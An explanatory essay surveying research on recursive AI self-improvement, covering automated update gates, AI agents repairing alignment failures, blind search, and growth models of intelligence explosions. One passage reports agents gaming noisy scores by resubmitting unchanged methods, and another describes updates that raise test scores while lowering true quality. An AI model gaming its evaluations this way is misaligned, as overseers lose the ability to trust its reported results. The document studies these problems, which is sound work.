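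Testing has theoretical limits too. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies automated gates, which accept or reject each proposed update. It proves that no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Adding randomness doesn't help, since no randomized gate can keep its chance of error to one in three or less on every update.

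This is a worst-case result, and an explosion doesn't need a perfect gate. A gate that missed nine out of ten real improvements could still let through enough to keep the loop going. Moser and colleagues have another result that is more troubling in practice. Real gates run tests of limited length on a limited number of proposals. Under those limits the guarantees hold again, but only for the test score. The researchers construct a series of updates in which every step raises that score and lowers the system's true quality.

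### Repairing ten known faults

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied repair by retraining in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, work done largely at Anthropic. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to fix, including deception, leaks of private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth).

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method, and spend about half an hour using it to train a small open model. A separate program then measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the training had closed. It combined results from three to five benchmarks, and the total was zero if the model failed to improve on any one of them. It also disqualified methods that significantly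 damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times the original size. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human one in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the comparison favored the AI, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each AI score was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

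Some agents exploited that noise on purpose. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result. Still, they are a small, real example of the problem Moser and colleagues describe, in which a score rises but the model does not improve.

Another experiment showed that a model can do useful repair work on a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't invent new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the repaired model scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

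These experiments test repair but hardly test detection, because the researchers chose the faults and supplied the measurements. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that when a failure has no benchmark, the agents have nothing to improve against. The repairs also don't contribute to an intelligence explosion by themselves, since a model that flatters its users less isn't necessarily better at AI research.

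Together, the 2026 studies suggest why AI agents can find a fault but fail to fix it. Chen's agents could use a score to check within an hour or so whether a repair had worked. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had pages of sensible criticism but no comparable measure of progress, and they couldn't turn the criticism into better research. If this pattern holds, agents' work will probably improve faster where it is easy to verify.

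### Blind search as a substitute

Yudkowsky's example of evolution shows that improvement doesn't require finding faults or deliberately designing repairs. Random changes can replace design if something preserves the ones that help, but the process can be very slow.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 random changes improves a program and that each test takes an hour. Blind search then takes about 1,000 hours, or six weeks, to find each improvement. A skilled designer whose proposals succeed one time in ten needs about ten hours. But 1,000 computers testing random changes in parallel would find an improvement every hour on average, so a developer can compensate for blind search by using more hardware instead of more time.

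That works only while useful changes are reasonably common. Yampolskiy describes the extreme case, a search through every possible program up to a given size. This is certain to find an improvement if there is one, but it would take far too long. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> strings of just 100 bits, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Evolution avoids this by making small changes to organisms that already work. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a compromise in which a language model proposes changes and test scores determine which ones are selected.

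In evolution, survival and reproduction determine which changes last. An AI system usually has to use a benchmark to select changes instead, and its score may stop reflecting its true quality.

The online essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* objects that intelligence may have less of an advantage over evolution than people assume. It argues that both rely on "dumb luck" for genuine novelty. Einstein had great insights partly because he could build on earlier discoveries. If a dramatic improvement in intelligence depends on ideas that nobody can foresee, a more intelligent system may not find them much sooner.

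Luck matters, but a searcher can improve its odds. In the example above, the chance of finding nothing in 5,000 random tries is less than 1%. The essay lists several advantages of intelligence, including thinking ahead, running experiments, learning from others' solutions and jumping "fitness gaps". A fitness gap exists when two changes help together but each is harmful alone. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of turning up, blind search will find both at once only about once in a million tries. A planner can make the first change because it expects the second. The Darwin Gödel Machine can sometimes cross a gap without foresight, because its archive keeps agents that are temporarily worse.

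The essay asks why nobody had seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess from nothing but the rules. Programs have since done so by playing against themselves, and they reached superhuman strength. But chess has a clear winner and a game takes very little compute to play, so this success is much weaker evidence about research in general than about problems whose solutions are easy to test. The essay also suggests that discoveries may get further apart as intelligence rises. That would lower the returns to intelligence, and better fault-finding might not make up for it.

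### Does the system have to want to improve?

Chalmers thought that a lack of motivation might prevent an explosion. The legal scholar Peter Salib develops a version of this idea in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. A more capable successor might have different goals and enough power to override the system that built it. An AI that understood this would have the same reason as humans to hesitate before building a more capable AI. The essay on low-priority risk adds that improvement might require too many resources, in which case a rational agent would do better to pursue its goals with the intelligence it already has.

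An AI doesn't need to want to become more capable to work on improvements, because someone else can instruct it to. Zhang and colleagues' system prompted each parent agent to modify itself, and Chen and colleagues assigned the repairs to theirs. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to keep giving such instructions, and if one model refused or did the work badly on purpose, they could train another.

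Salib's argument also gets weaker if an AI can make its successor share its goals. Demski and colleagues' work on agents that preserve their properties is an early attempt to work out when this would be possible, and Sonnet 5's repair of Opus 4.8 shows that one model can change some of another's behaviour. Neither comes close to guaranteeing that a much more capable successor would keep its predecessor's goals. Motivation could therefore become a real constraint if AI systems start choosing their own projects, because humans would no longer supply the motive. Even then, the loop would stop only if every system capable of continuing it held back, including any that cared little about its own survival.

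## Can progress accelerate when returns to intelligence do not rise?

Even if AI systems can find and repair their own faults, each repair will probably be harder to find than the last. Progress can still accelerate, because a repair can also increase the number of researchers looking for the next one.

A toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, shows how progress can accelerate without rising returns to intelligence. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The next doubling takes three papers and the one after that takes 4.5, so each doubling takes 50% more papers than the last. But two researchers write three papers in a month and a half, and four researchers write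 4.5 in just over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and if the pattern continues, efficiency passes every finite level within eight months.

In Forethought's other example, each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18). The doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. Ideas get harder to find in both examples. Because the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up if the number of papers per doubling grows by less than a factor of two, and slows down if it grows by more.

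### The power-law model

A simple equation covers both examples. Let *A* be the technology level, measured as algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that

speed of improvement = *k* × *A*<sup>*p*</sup>

where *k* is a constant (unrelated to Yudkowsky's multiplication factor). The exponent *p* is the total elasticity, and the growth rate is *k* × *A*<sup>*p*−1</sup>. So each time *A* doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2<sup>*p*−1</sup>, and the next doubling takes 2<sup>1−*p*</sup> times as long as the last.

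If *p* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, but *A* still grows without limit. At *p* = 0.5, it eventually grows with the square of time. If *p* is exactly 1, all doublings take the same time, so growth is exponential. If *p* is above 1, the doublings get shorter by a constant ratio, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. With *p* = 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the next three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the model has a singularity at 24 months.

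So in this model a constant *p* above 1 is enough for the strongest kind of explosion. But the equation treats improvement as continuous, and a singularity is much harder to reach if improvements arrive in separate cycles.

### Where the elasticity comes from

The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation in 1995 that splits *p* into parts. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes how recent work applies it to AI:

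speed of improvement = δ × *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

Here *L* is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The duplication parameter λ is at most 1. If it is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The idea-difficulty parameter β measures how quickly good ideas run out. If it is 0.4, the growth rate achievable by a team of fixed size falls by 24% each time the technology level doubles.

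With a fixed number of human researchers, *p* is 1 − β, so progress slows whenever ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the first doubling takes 12 months, ten doublings would take about 47 years. According to Jones, real economies have grown steadily because better technology has supported a growing population, which has supplied more researchers.

AI shortens this loop, because a laboratory can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has room on its chips. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the hardware multiplied by the algorithmic efficiency. When the hardware stays fixed, *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The technology level then affects the speed of improvement twice, through the workforce with exponent λ and directly with exponent 1 − β. Adding the exponents gives

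*p* = 1 + λ − β

Progress accelerates when *p* is above 1, that is, when λ is greater than β. Doubling efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup> because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2<sup>β</sup> because their problems are harder.

In each of the following cases the first doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings make the technology about a thousand times as efficient.

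| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total elasticity, *p* | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten doublings | about 70 months | 120 months | about 242 months |

In the first case, the model reaches its singularity after about 93 months, only 23 months after the tenth doubling.

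Ord points out that this models an efficiency explosion, or "labour explosion", in which the AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter and would presumably do some of both.

### Two quantities called r

The condition that λ is greater than β is often written as *r* > 1, where *r*, the returns to research, is λ divided by β.

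To see why this ratio measures returns, suppose the research workforce grows just fast enough to keep technology growing steadily. Its growth has to offset the rising difficulty of ideas, so λ times the growth rate of the workforce must equal β times the growth rate of technology. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, technology grows 1.5 times as fast as the workforce. Under steady growth, cumulative research effort grows at the same rate as the workforce, so technology doubles 1.5 times each time cumulative effort doubles. Forethought uses *r* in this sense. The definition doesn't depend on who does the research, so economists can estimate *r* from the work of human researchers before any AI can replace them.

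Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent called *p* here. In Jones's model with AI labour, *r* and *p* cross 1 at the same point, so a reader who confuses them will still correctly predict whether progress accelerates, but will get the pace wrong. In the first case above, *r* is 1.5 and *p* is 1.2. Someone who took 1.5 for the exponent would expect ten doublings in about 40 months instead of 70.

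Even a correct value of *r* doesn't determine the pace, because *r* is only the ratio of λ to β. If researchers never duplicated one another's work (λ = 1) and β were two thirds, *r* would still be 1.5, but ten doublings would take about 52 months. In Forethought's illustrations, which ignore duplication, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last at *r* = 0.7 and 63% as long as the last at *r* = 3.

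### Which returns have to rise?

The three cases also show that the answer depends heavily on what "returns" means. This table compares the laboratory at the start and after ten doublings.

| After ten doublings | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 4 times as high | unchanged | a quarter |
| Percentage gain per researcher-month | 1/256 | 1/1,024 | 1/4,096 |
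| Absolute gain per researcher-month | 4 times as large | unchanged | a quarter |
| Absolute gain from a team of fixed size | 64 times as large | 32 times as large | 16 times as large |
| Total elasticity | still 1.2 | still 1 | still 0.8 |

In the first column, the percentage gain per researcher-month falls to less than 0.5% of its original value, yet the laboratory's growth rate quadruples. Acceleration therefore does not require rising returns in this sense, nor does it require a rise in the total elasticity.

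The absolute gain per researcher-month does rise in the first column. It rises by the same factor as the growth rate because the number of researchers is proportional to the technology level, so dividing the total gain by either one gives the same pattern. In this model, saying that each researcher-month yields a larger absolute gain is another way of saying that progress is accelerating, so it can hardly explain the acceleration.

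For a team of fixed size, by contrast, the absolute gain rises in all three cases, including the one where progress slows, because 24% of a level a thousand times higher is much more than 24% of the original level. A rising absolute gain is therefore not sufficient for progress to accelerate. It is necessary if λ is at most 1 and labour rises only in proportion to efficiency, because progress then accelerates only if β is below 1.

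### When AI researchers also get smarter

The models above assume that a 1% rise in efficiency brings 1% more research labour. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and add AI capabilities as a separate step. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency is

*d* + (*a* × *b*) > 1

The elasticity *d* measures the direct path, which is how much the speed of improvement changes when efficiency is 1% higher and capabilities stay the same. The other two elasticities make up the path through capabilities. The first, *a*, is how much capabilities rise when efficiency rises by 1%, and the second, *b*, is how much improvement speeds up when capabilities rise by 1%. Jones's model with AI labour is the special case where *d* = 1 − β, *a* = 1 and *b* = λ.

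In the first case of the earlier tables, *d* and *b* are both 0.6, and the total is 1.2. If a 1% gain in efficiency raised capabilities by only 0.5%, the total would fall to 0.9 and progress would slow, even though the returns to research, *r*, were still 1.5. An *r* above 1 is therefore not enough for progress to accelerate if efficiency gains raise capabilities too little.

The path through capabilities can also make up for very poor returns elsewhere. Suppose that β is 1.2 and λ is 0.8, so ideas get harder to find so quickly that the absolute gain from a fixed team falls, and *r* is only about 0.67. If better algorithms make AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous, a 1% rise in efficiency might increase effective research labour by 2%. The direct path then contributes −0.2 and the path through capabilities contributes 1.6, for a total of 1.4. Progress accelerates even though each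 unit of effective labour produces a smaller absolute gain than before, because the amount of effective labour grows quickly enough to compensate.

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition to show this trade-off. When *d* is below 1, progress accelerates only if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the returns to research, the elasticity of research effort to capabilities, and the elasticity of capabilities to efficiency. In the last example, the product is about 1.33. Forethought keeps the threshold for *r* at 1 through its choice of units. It counts a capability improvement as one doubling of the software if the improvement adds as much to the AI's cognitive output as doubling efficiency would.

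### Acceleration with a falling elasticity

All the cases so far have constant elasticities. Ord allows for changing elasticities by letting the speed of improvement be any function *f*(*A*) of the technology level.

At a speed of *f*(*A*), a tiny improvement d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), just as a mile at 60 miles an hour takes a sixtieth of an hour. Adding up these times from the starting level *A*<sub>0</sub> gives the total time that *A* needs to pass every finite level:

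*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*<sub>0</sub> to infinity

If this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition, there is a singularity at time *t*\*. The speed must also stay above zero at every level, because progress that stops at some level never reaches any higher returns beyond it. For the power law, the integral is finite exactly when *p* is above 1.

If *f*(*A*) is *A* × log *A*, where log is the natural logarithm, the growth rate is proportional to log *A* and rises without limit, but there is no singularity because the integral doesn't converge. If *f*(*A*) is *A* × (log *A*)<sup>2</sup>, the integral converges, so there is a singularity. The elasticities of the two functions are 1 + 1/log *A* and 1 + 2/log *A*, and both fall steadily towards 1 as *A* grows.

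Suppose that each process starts at *A* = 10 and takes 12 months to reach 100.

| Technology level | Months with *A* log *A* | Elasticity | Months with *A* (log *A*)<sup>2</sup> | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.43 | 0 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 12 | 1.22 | 12 | 1.43 |
| 10,000 | 24 | 1.11 | 18 | 1.22 |
| 10<sup>8</sup> | 36 | 1.05 | 21 | 1.11 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 48 | 1.03 | 22.5 | 1.05 |

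With *A* log *A*, the technology level squares every 12 months and is finite on every future date. With *A* (log *A*)<sup>2</sup>, the first squaring takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the level passes every finite value before month 24. The total elasticity falls throughout. A finite-time singularity, the strongest sense of "explosion", therefore doesn't require rising returns, even when returns are measured by total elasticity.

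The two processes can also have the same elasticity at different levels of *A*. An elasticity of 1.11, for example, fits both *A* log *A* when *A* is 10,000 and *A* (log *A*)<sup>2</sup> when *A* is 100 million, but only the second leads to a singularity. Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from returns over a finite period without strong assumptions about the shape of *f*. He still counts a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for a singularity, and suggests also looking at how the elasticity has been changing.

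Returns don't even have to stay above the threshold throughout. Suppose a system starts at a level of 100, grows by 10% a month at first, and has an elasticity of 2, which would bring a singularity after ten months. When it reaches 200, something holds its speed constant, so the elasticity drops to zero and monthly growth falls from 20% to 10% by the time the system reaches 400. The obstacle then disappears and the elasticity returns to 2. The singularity still comes, twenty months after the start instead of ten.

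Conversely, an elasticity that always stays above 1 may not lead to anything very dramatic. A monthly growth rate could rise from 10% to 15%, then 17.5%, closing half the remaining gap to 20% each time. This self-sustaining acceleration lasts forever, but in the long run it looks the same as ordinary exponential growth of 20% a month.

### Does self-improvement either flatline or blow up?

In a post of 1 December 2008, summarised in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued that a process that is good at developing other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" (his word for a sudden runaway rise) when it works on itself. He did not expect steady progress, and thought progress at anything like a human pace extremely unlikely.

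Yudkowsky gives a mathematical version in *sustained strong recursion*, an online exchange with the economist Robin Hanson and others. He starts with a curve of progress over time, *y* = *F*(*t*), then uses the same function to make the speed of progress depend on the level already reached, d*y*/d*t* = *F*(*y*). He calls this "adding a recursion".

| Progress without the recursion | Progress with the recursion |
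|---|---|
| Levels off at a ceiling | At most a straight line in the long run |
| Grows like log *t* | Slightly faster than a straight line |
| Grows like √*t* | Grows with the square of time |
| Grows in a straight line | Exponential growth |
| Grows with the square of time | Finite-time singularity |

Recursion makes each of these curves steeper, sometimes much steeper, but the outcomes don't fall into two groups. Yudkowsky accepts that most AIs would not take off, and that a process with flat or bounded output can stay stuck for a very long time. He explains the failure of self-optimizing compilers this way. Another participant objected that if adding a recursion means adding a power to the growth equation, it is an open question which AI systems would do that.

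He is right that small differences matter a great deal. In the power-law model, growth is exponential only if *p* is exactly 1. At any other value, it diverges further from exponential with every doubling. If the first doubling takes 12 months, a millionfold improvement takes 87 months when *p* is 1.2 and about a century when *p* is 0.8.

But progress below the threshold can still be fast, so "flatline" is a poor description of it. At *p* = 0.999, technology eventually grows like the thousandth power of time. Forethought's example with *r* = 0.7 counts as a fizzle, yet if the first doubling takes a month, the software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. Forethought roughly estimates that AI is already improving about that fast, though current progress also benefits from more and better hardware.

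Over a finite range, growth is also nearly steady when *p* is close to 1, even if it isn't exactly 1. The first ten doublings take 103 months at *p* = 1.05, 120 months at *p* = 1 and 141 months at *p* = 0.95. Someone watching that thousandfold rise would have trouble telling these curves apart, particularly with noisy data. At *p* = 1.05 the model has a singularity, but only after about 29 years, which leaves plenty of time for *p* to change.

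The claim that steady growth requires an improbable coincidence also depends on the power law. Ord compares the usual argument to choosing *p* at random, which would almost never give exactly 1. If we also choose the shape of the function, it could be *A* log *A*, which gives acceleration that never reaches a singularity. Ord suggests this could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of *A*, because researchers learn a little from one another's work. Their total contribution would then grow as *A* log *A*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same argument in 2003, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge. Ord admits that some duplication of work, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily push a process out of this narrow range.

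People might also keep growth steady on purpose. Forethought suggests that governments and companies could restrict AI development when it seems too fast and lift the restrictions when it seems too slow, as many countries tightened and relaxed their rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. Growth could then stay close to exponential even if the underlying returns did not happen to be at the level that produces exponential growth.

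Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that self-improvement will be gradual. It is a much weaker reason to think that only two outcomes are likely, and it gives no way to tell in advance which side of the threshold a real AI system is on.

### The same progress on another scale

The choice of scale also complicates the question of whether progress flatlines or explodes, because changing the scale can turn one kind of growth into another. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains 50 points every year becomes about 33% stronger every year if strength is measured by those odds. If the program had been designing its own successors, the elasticity would have been 0 on the Elo scale and 1 on the strength scale, even though its play would have been the same.

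A logarithmic scale has the same effect on the other models. Let *B* be log *A*.

| Speed of improvement in *A* | Elasticity on the scale of *A* | Elasticity on the scale of *B* | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1 | 0 | No |
| *A* log *A* | Falls towards 1 | 1 | No |
| *A* (log *A*)<sup>2</sup> | Falls towards 1 | 2 | Yes |
| *A*<sup>1.2</sup> | 1.2 | Rises without limit | Yes |

An elasticity that is constant on one scale can rise on another, and one that falls can become constant. Whether progress accelerates can also depend on the scale. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, the growth rate of *A* rises over time, but log *A* grows at a steady exponential rate. So "returns must keep rising" may be true of a process on one scale and false of the same process on another. The last column avoids this problem because its integral adds up the times taken to climb from each level to the next,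 and relabelling the levels doesn't change those times.

However, a change of scale preserves the singularity only if both scales are unbounded. Ord's counterexample is mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI makes one mistake per 100 hours of work, and its developers cut the error rate by a tenth of its original value each month. The AI works for 200 hours between mistakes after five months and 1,000 hours after nine, and after ten months it makes no mistakes. The mean time between failures has gone to infinity along exactly the curve that the power law gives for *p* = 2, but the error rate has only fallen in a straight line to zero, and the share of correct answers has risen to 100%.

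For such cases, Ord borrows the distinction in physics between real singularities and coordinate singularities, which are artefacts of the coordinates used. The first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, contained a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was a coordinate singularity. The singularity in the mean time between failures is of the same kind, since a different measure removes it.

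One of the most widely used measures of AI progress has a similar property. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. Ord argues that an infinite time horizon would only mean that the model is perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test. The model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve far harder problems of the same kind with less computation. Algorithmic efficiency might have the same limitation. Unlimited computing power would solve many problems, but Ord doubts that it would be enough with present methods in fields where nobody has a clean way to score an answer.

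## Can faster cycles or more hardware take the place of rising returns?

In the power-law model, every improvement, however small, immediately speeds up the search for the next one. Real AI systems improve in steps, because someone has to train, test and install a better system before it can contribute to research. The length of those steps can matter as much as the size of the gains. Laboratories also add hardware over time, whereas most of the calculations so far have held it fixed. Better AI brings in money to buy chips and can help design and build them.

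### Ord's model of separate cycles

Feedback between a microphone and a speaker also comes in steps. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord imagines them 30 metres apart, so the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them and the volume jumps at that interval. Steps that short hardly matter, so a continuous equation describes the noise well enough. But a step in AI research can last for months or years.

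Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the *generation time*. His model records how much capability each cycle adds and how long the cycle takes, and adding up the generation times gives the calendar date on which each cycle ends. He then proves that the model has a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many cycles. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
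- The gains add up to infinity. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles fit before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't make capability infinite. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays below a ceiling however many cycles there are. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains don't, infinitely many cycles finish before a fixed date and carry capability past every finite level. So a loop that fails one of these conditions can't make up for it by doing better on the other.

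The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in 1985. AIs take over the research behind Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing speed, and their first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and the tenth less than a day and a half. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4, the model has a singularity after four years, even though every cycle brings the same proportional gain.

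Solomonoff's times assume that each doubling takes the same amount of research. If each took 50% more than the last, the singularity would come after eight years instead of four. Ord points out that Moore's Law has in fact required more and more labour and capital.

The roboticist Hans Moravec refined the model in 1999 and 2003 and found that computing speed doesn't have to keep doubling for a singularity to occur. Suppose the first cycle takes 12 months. If the second generation of machines is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times and the fourth sixteen times, the cycles take 12, 3, 1.3 and 0.75 months, and even infinitely many cycles take less than 20 months in total. If the machines are only two, three and four times as fast, the cycles take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

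Even a fixed gain per cycle can produce a singularity in the model. Suppose a system starts at a level of 100 and gains 10 points per cycle, and the cycles take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on. The model then reaches a singularity after 24 months. But one minute before that, the system has completed only 20 cycles and reached 300. By the time it reaches 650, each cycle has to take less than a nanosecond, which is about three ticks of an ordinary processor's clock. The theorem holds, but a real system with fixed gains would hit some physical limit long before it became impressive.

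### Huge gains without a singularity

If every cycle takes the same time, a singularity is impossible, no matter how quickly the gains grow. Suppose the speed of improvement is the square of the current level, a total elasticity of 2. In the continuous model, a system that starts at 1 reaches infinity after one year. If it instead improves once a year, adding the square of its current level each time, its level remains finite after any number of years.

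| Years | Continuous improvement | One improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | Infinity | 2 |
| 3 | – | 42 |
| 5 | – | 3,263,442 |
| 10 | – | A number with 209 digits |

The yearly version has a finite level on every date, although that level is very high by year ten. With separate cycles, a constant elasticity above 1 no longer guarantees a singularity unless the cycles also get shorter.

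Ord gives two examples close to the boundary. In the first, each cycle multiplies capability *A* by 2<sup>*A*</sup>, but there is no singularity because the generation times shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In the second, the *n*th cycle adds just 1/*n* to capability, but the generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup>, and this is enough to produce a singularity. If both systems start at 1 and their first cycles take a year, the first passes 10<sup>600</sup> in just over two years. By then the second has reached about 3, and its singularity is still almost a century away. Whether a model has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how much capability grows over any period that people would plan for.

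For ordinary growth, shorter cycles and larger gains per cycle are interchangeable. A loop that doubles capability every second grows as fast as one that quadruples it every two seconds. Only a singularity requires cycle length to shrink towards zero.

### Is saved time a return to intelligence?

Shorter cycles may be a form of returns to intelligence rather than an alternative to rising returns, depending on what shortens them. In Solomonoff's model, better AI researchers finish their work sooner, so the time saved is a return to their own improvement.

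The total elasticity already includes the time saved by faster cycles. The average speed of improvement over a cycle is the gain divided by the cycle's length. If a 1% rise in capability makes the gain *s*% larger and the cycle *u*% shorter, the speed rises by roughly (*s* + *u*)%, so the total elasticity is roughly *s* + *u*. In Solomonoff's model, *s* and *u* are both 1, so the elasticity is a constant 2.

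Chalmers's proportionality thesis corresponds to *s* = 1, which by itself gives exponential growth. If better AI also keeps shortening the cycle, even slightly, growth becomes faster than exponential.

Time savings can also make up for gains that are too small to accelerate growth on their own. For example, if *s* is 0.8, the percentage gain per cycle shrinks as the system improves, so growth slows if cycles stay the same length. If *u* is 0.3, the elasticity rises to 1.1 and growth accelerates. As long as the time savings continue, the cycle lengths add up to a finite total, so the model has a singularity.

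In the example with fixed gains of 10 points, returns are much stronger than the gains suggest. If better AI makes each cycle half as long as the last, the elasticity is about 7 at a level of 100 and about 14 at 200. Judged by the gains alone, returns would seem flat in absolute terms and falling in percentage terms.

Changes from outside the loop can also shorten a cycle. A laboratory's managers might cut a four-week approval process to one week. Research then moves faster, but the change doesn't make the next cycle any shorter than this one.

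*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) analyses a loop in which an improvement leads to better research after a delay. It defines a reproduction number as the strength of the feedback divided by how quickly further progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from cycle to cycle if this number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The length of the delay doesn't affect whether the effect grows or fades, so cutting the delay once can't turn a fading loop into a self-amplifying one.

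The delay limits how fast the effect can grow, because each cycle can multiply the effect by at most the reproduction number, however much research effort a laboratory adds. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the effect can grow 2.25-fold in a year if a cycle takes six months, and about fivefold if it takes three. Beyond some point, shortening the cycle helps more than adding researchers.

### Why cycles can't keep getting shorter

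Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Inventing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Improving pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. Redesigning the scaffold around a model can take seconds, but the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting the scaffold without changing the model will probably run out of improvements quickly.

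Forethought treats the months needed to train each new generation as one of the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms could shorten training as well as improve the model. If they kept shortening it fast enough, the generation times could meet the Zeno condition, but Ord expects those times to stop falling at some minimum.

Extra researchers can't speed up steps that depend on one another. If ten experiments take a day each, and each needs the result of the one before, the series takes ten days whether the laboratory has ten AI researchers or a million. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives limits on parallel work as a reason a singularity might come later than simple models suggest.

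A minimum cycle time rules out a singularity but still allows extremely fast growth. Suppose no cycle in Solomonoff's model can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 46.5 months and make computers 32 times as fast. After that, speed doubles every month, or rises 4,096-fold each year. If each cycle instead added a fixed amount of speed, growth would eventually become linear.

Ord finds a constant percentage gain per cycle quite plausible. An intelligence explosion might then go through four phases:

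1. Human researchers set the pace, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the research and shortens the cycles, so the growth rate rises.
3. The cycles reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

The percentage gain per cycle is the same in the first three phases, and growth accelerates only while the cycles get shorter. Ord therefore suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

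### A single tenfold speed-up

Progress can become dangerously fast even if it never accelerates after an initial jump. In Ord's example, each year brings as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade. If algorithmic efficiency would otherwise triple every year, an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, ten years of progress in one year would raise it about 59,000-fold.

This is a large rise in the pace of progress but not a self-sustaining acceleration. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) would still count it as an intelligence explosion if progress became fast enough, even without further acceleration.

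The tenfold pace would be hard to maintain, though. The human-only curve depends on research teams and chip stocks that grow every year. If these keep growing at their old pace while AI gives research a one-time tenfold speed-up, they soon grow too slowly to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In Jones's model with β = 0.4 and efficiency that previously tripled every year, the first year brings about 4.3 years' worth of progress instead of ten. By the end of that year, progress is only 2.4 times as fast as before the speed-up. Staying on Ord's curve would require research inputs to grow ten times as fast too, or AI to keep becoming more useful.

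### Hardware as part of the loop

More hardware can compensate for weak returns. In the earlier case where λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, progress on fixed chips slows. If the laboratory's stock of chips doubles every year instead, efficiency growth eventually settles at two doublings a year. That growth is steady rather than accelerating, and it lasts only as long as the stock of chips keeps doubling.

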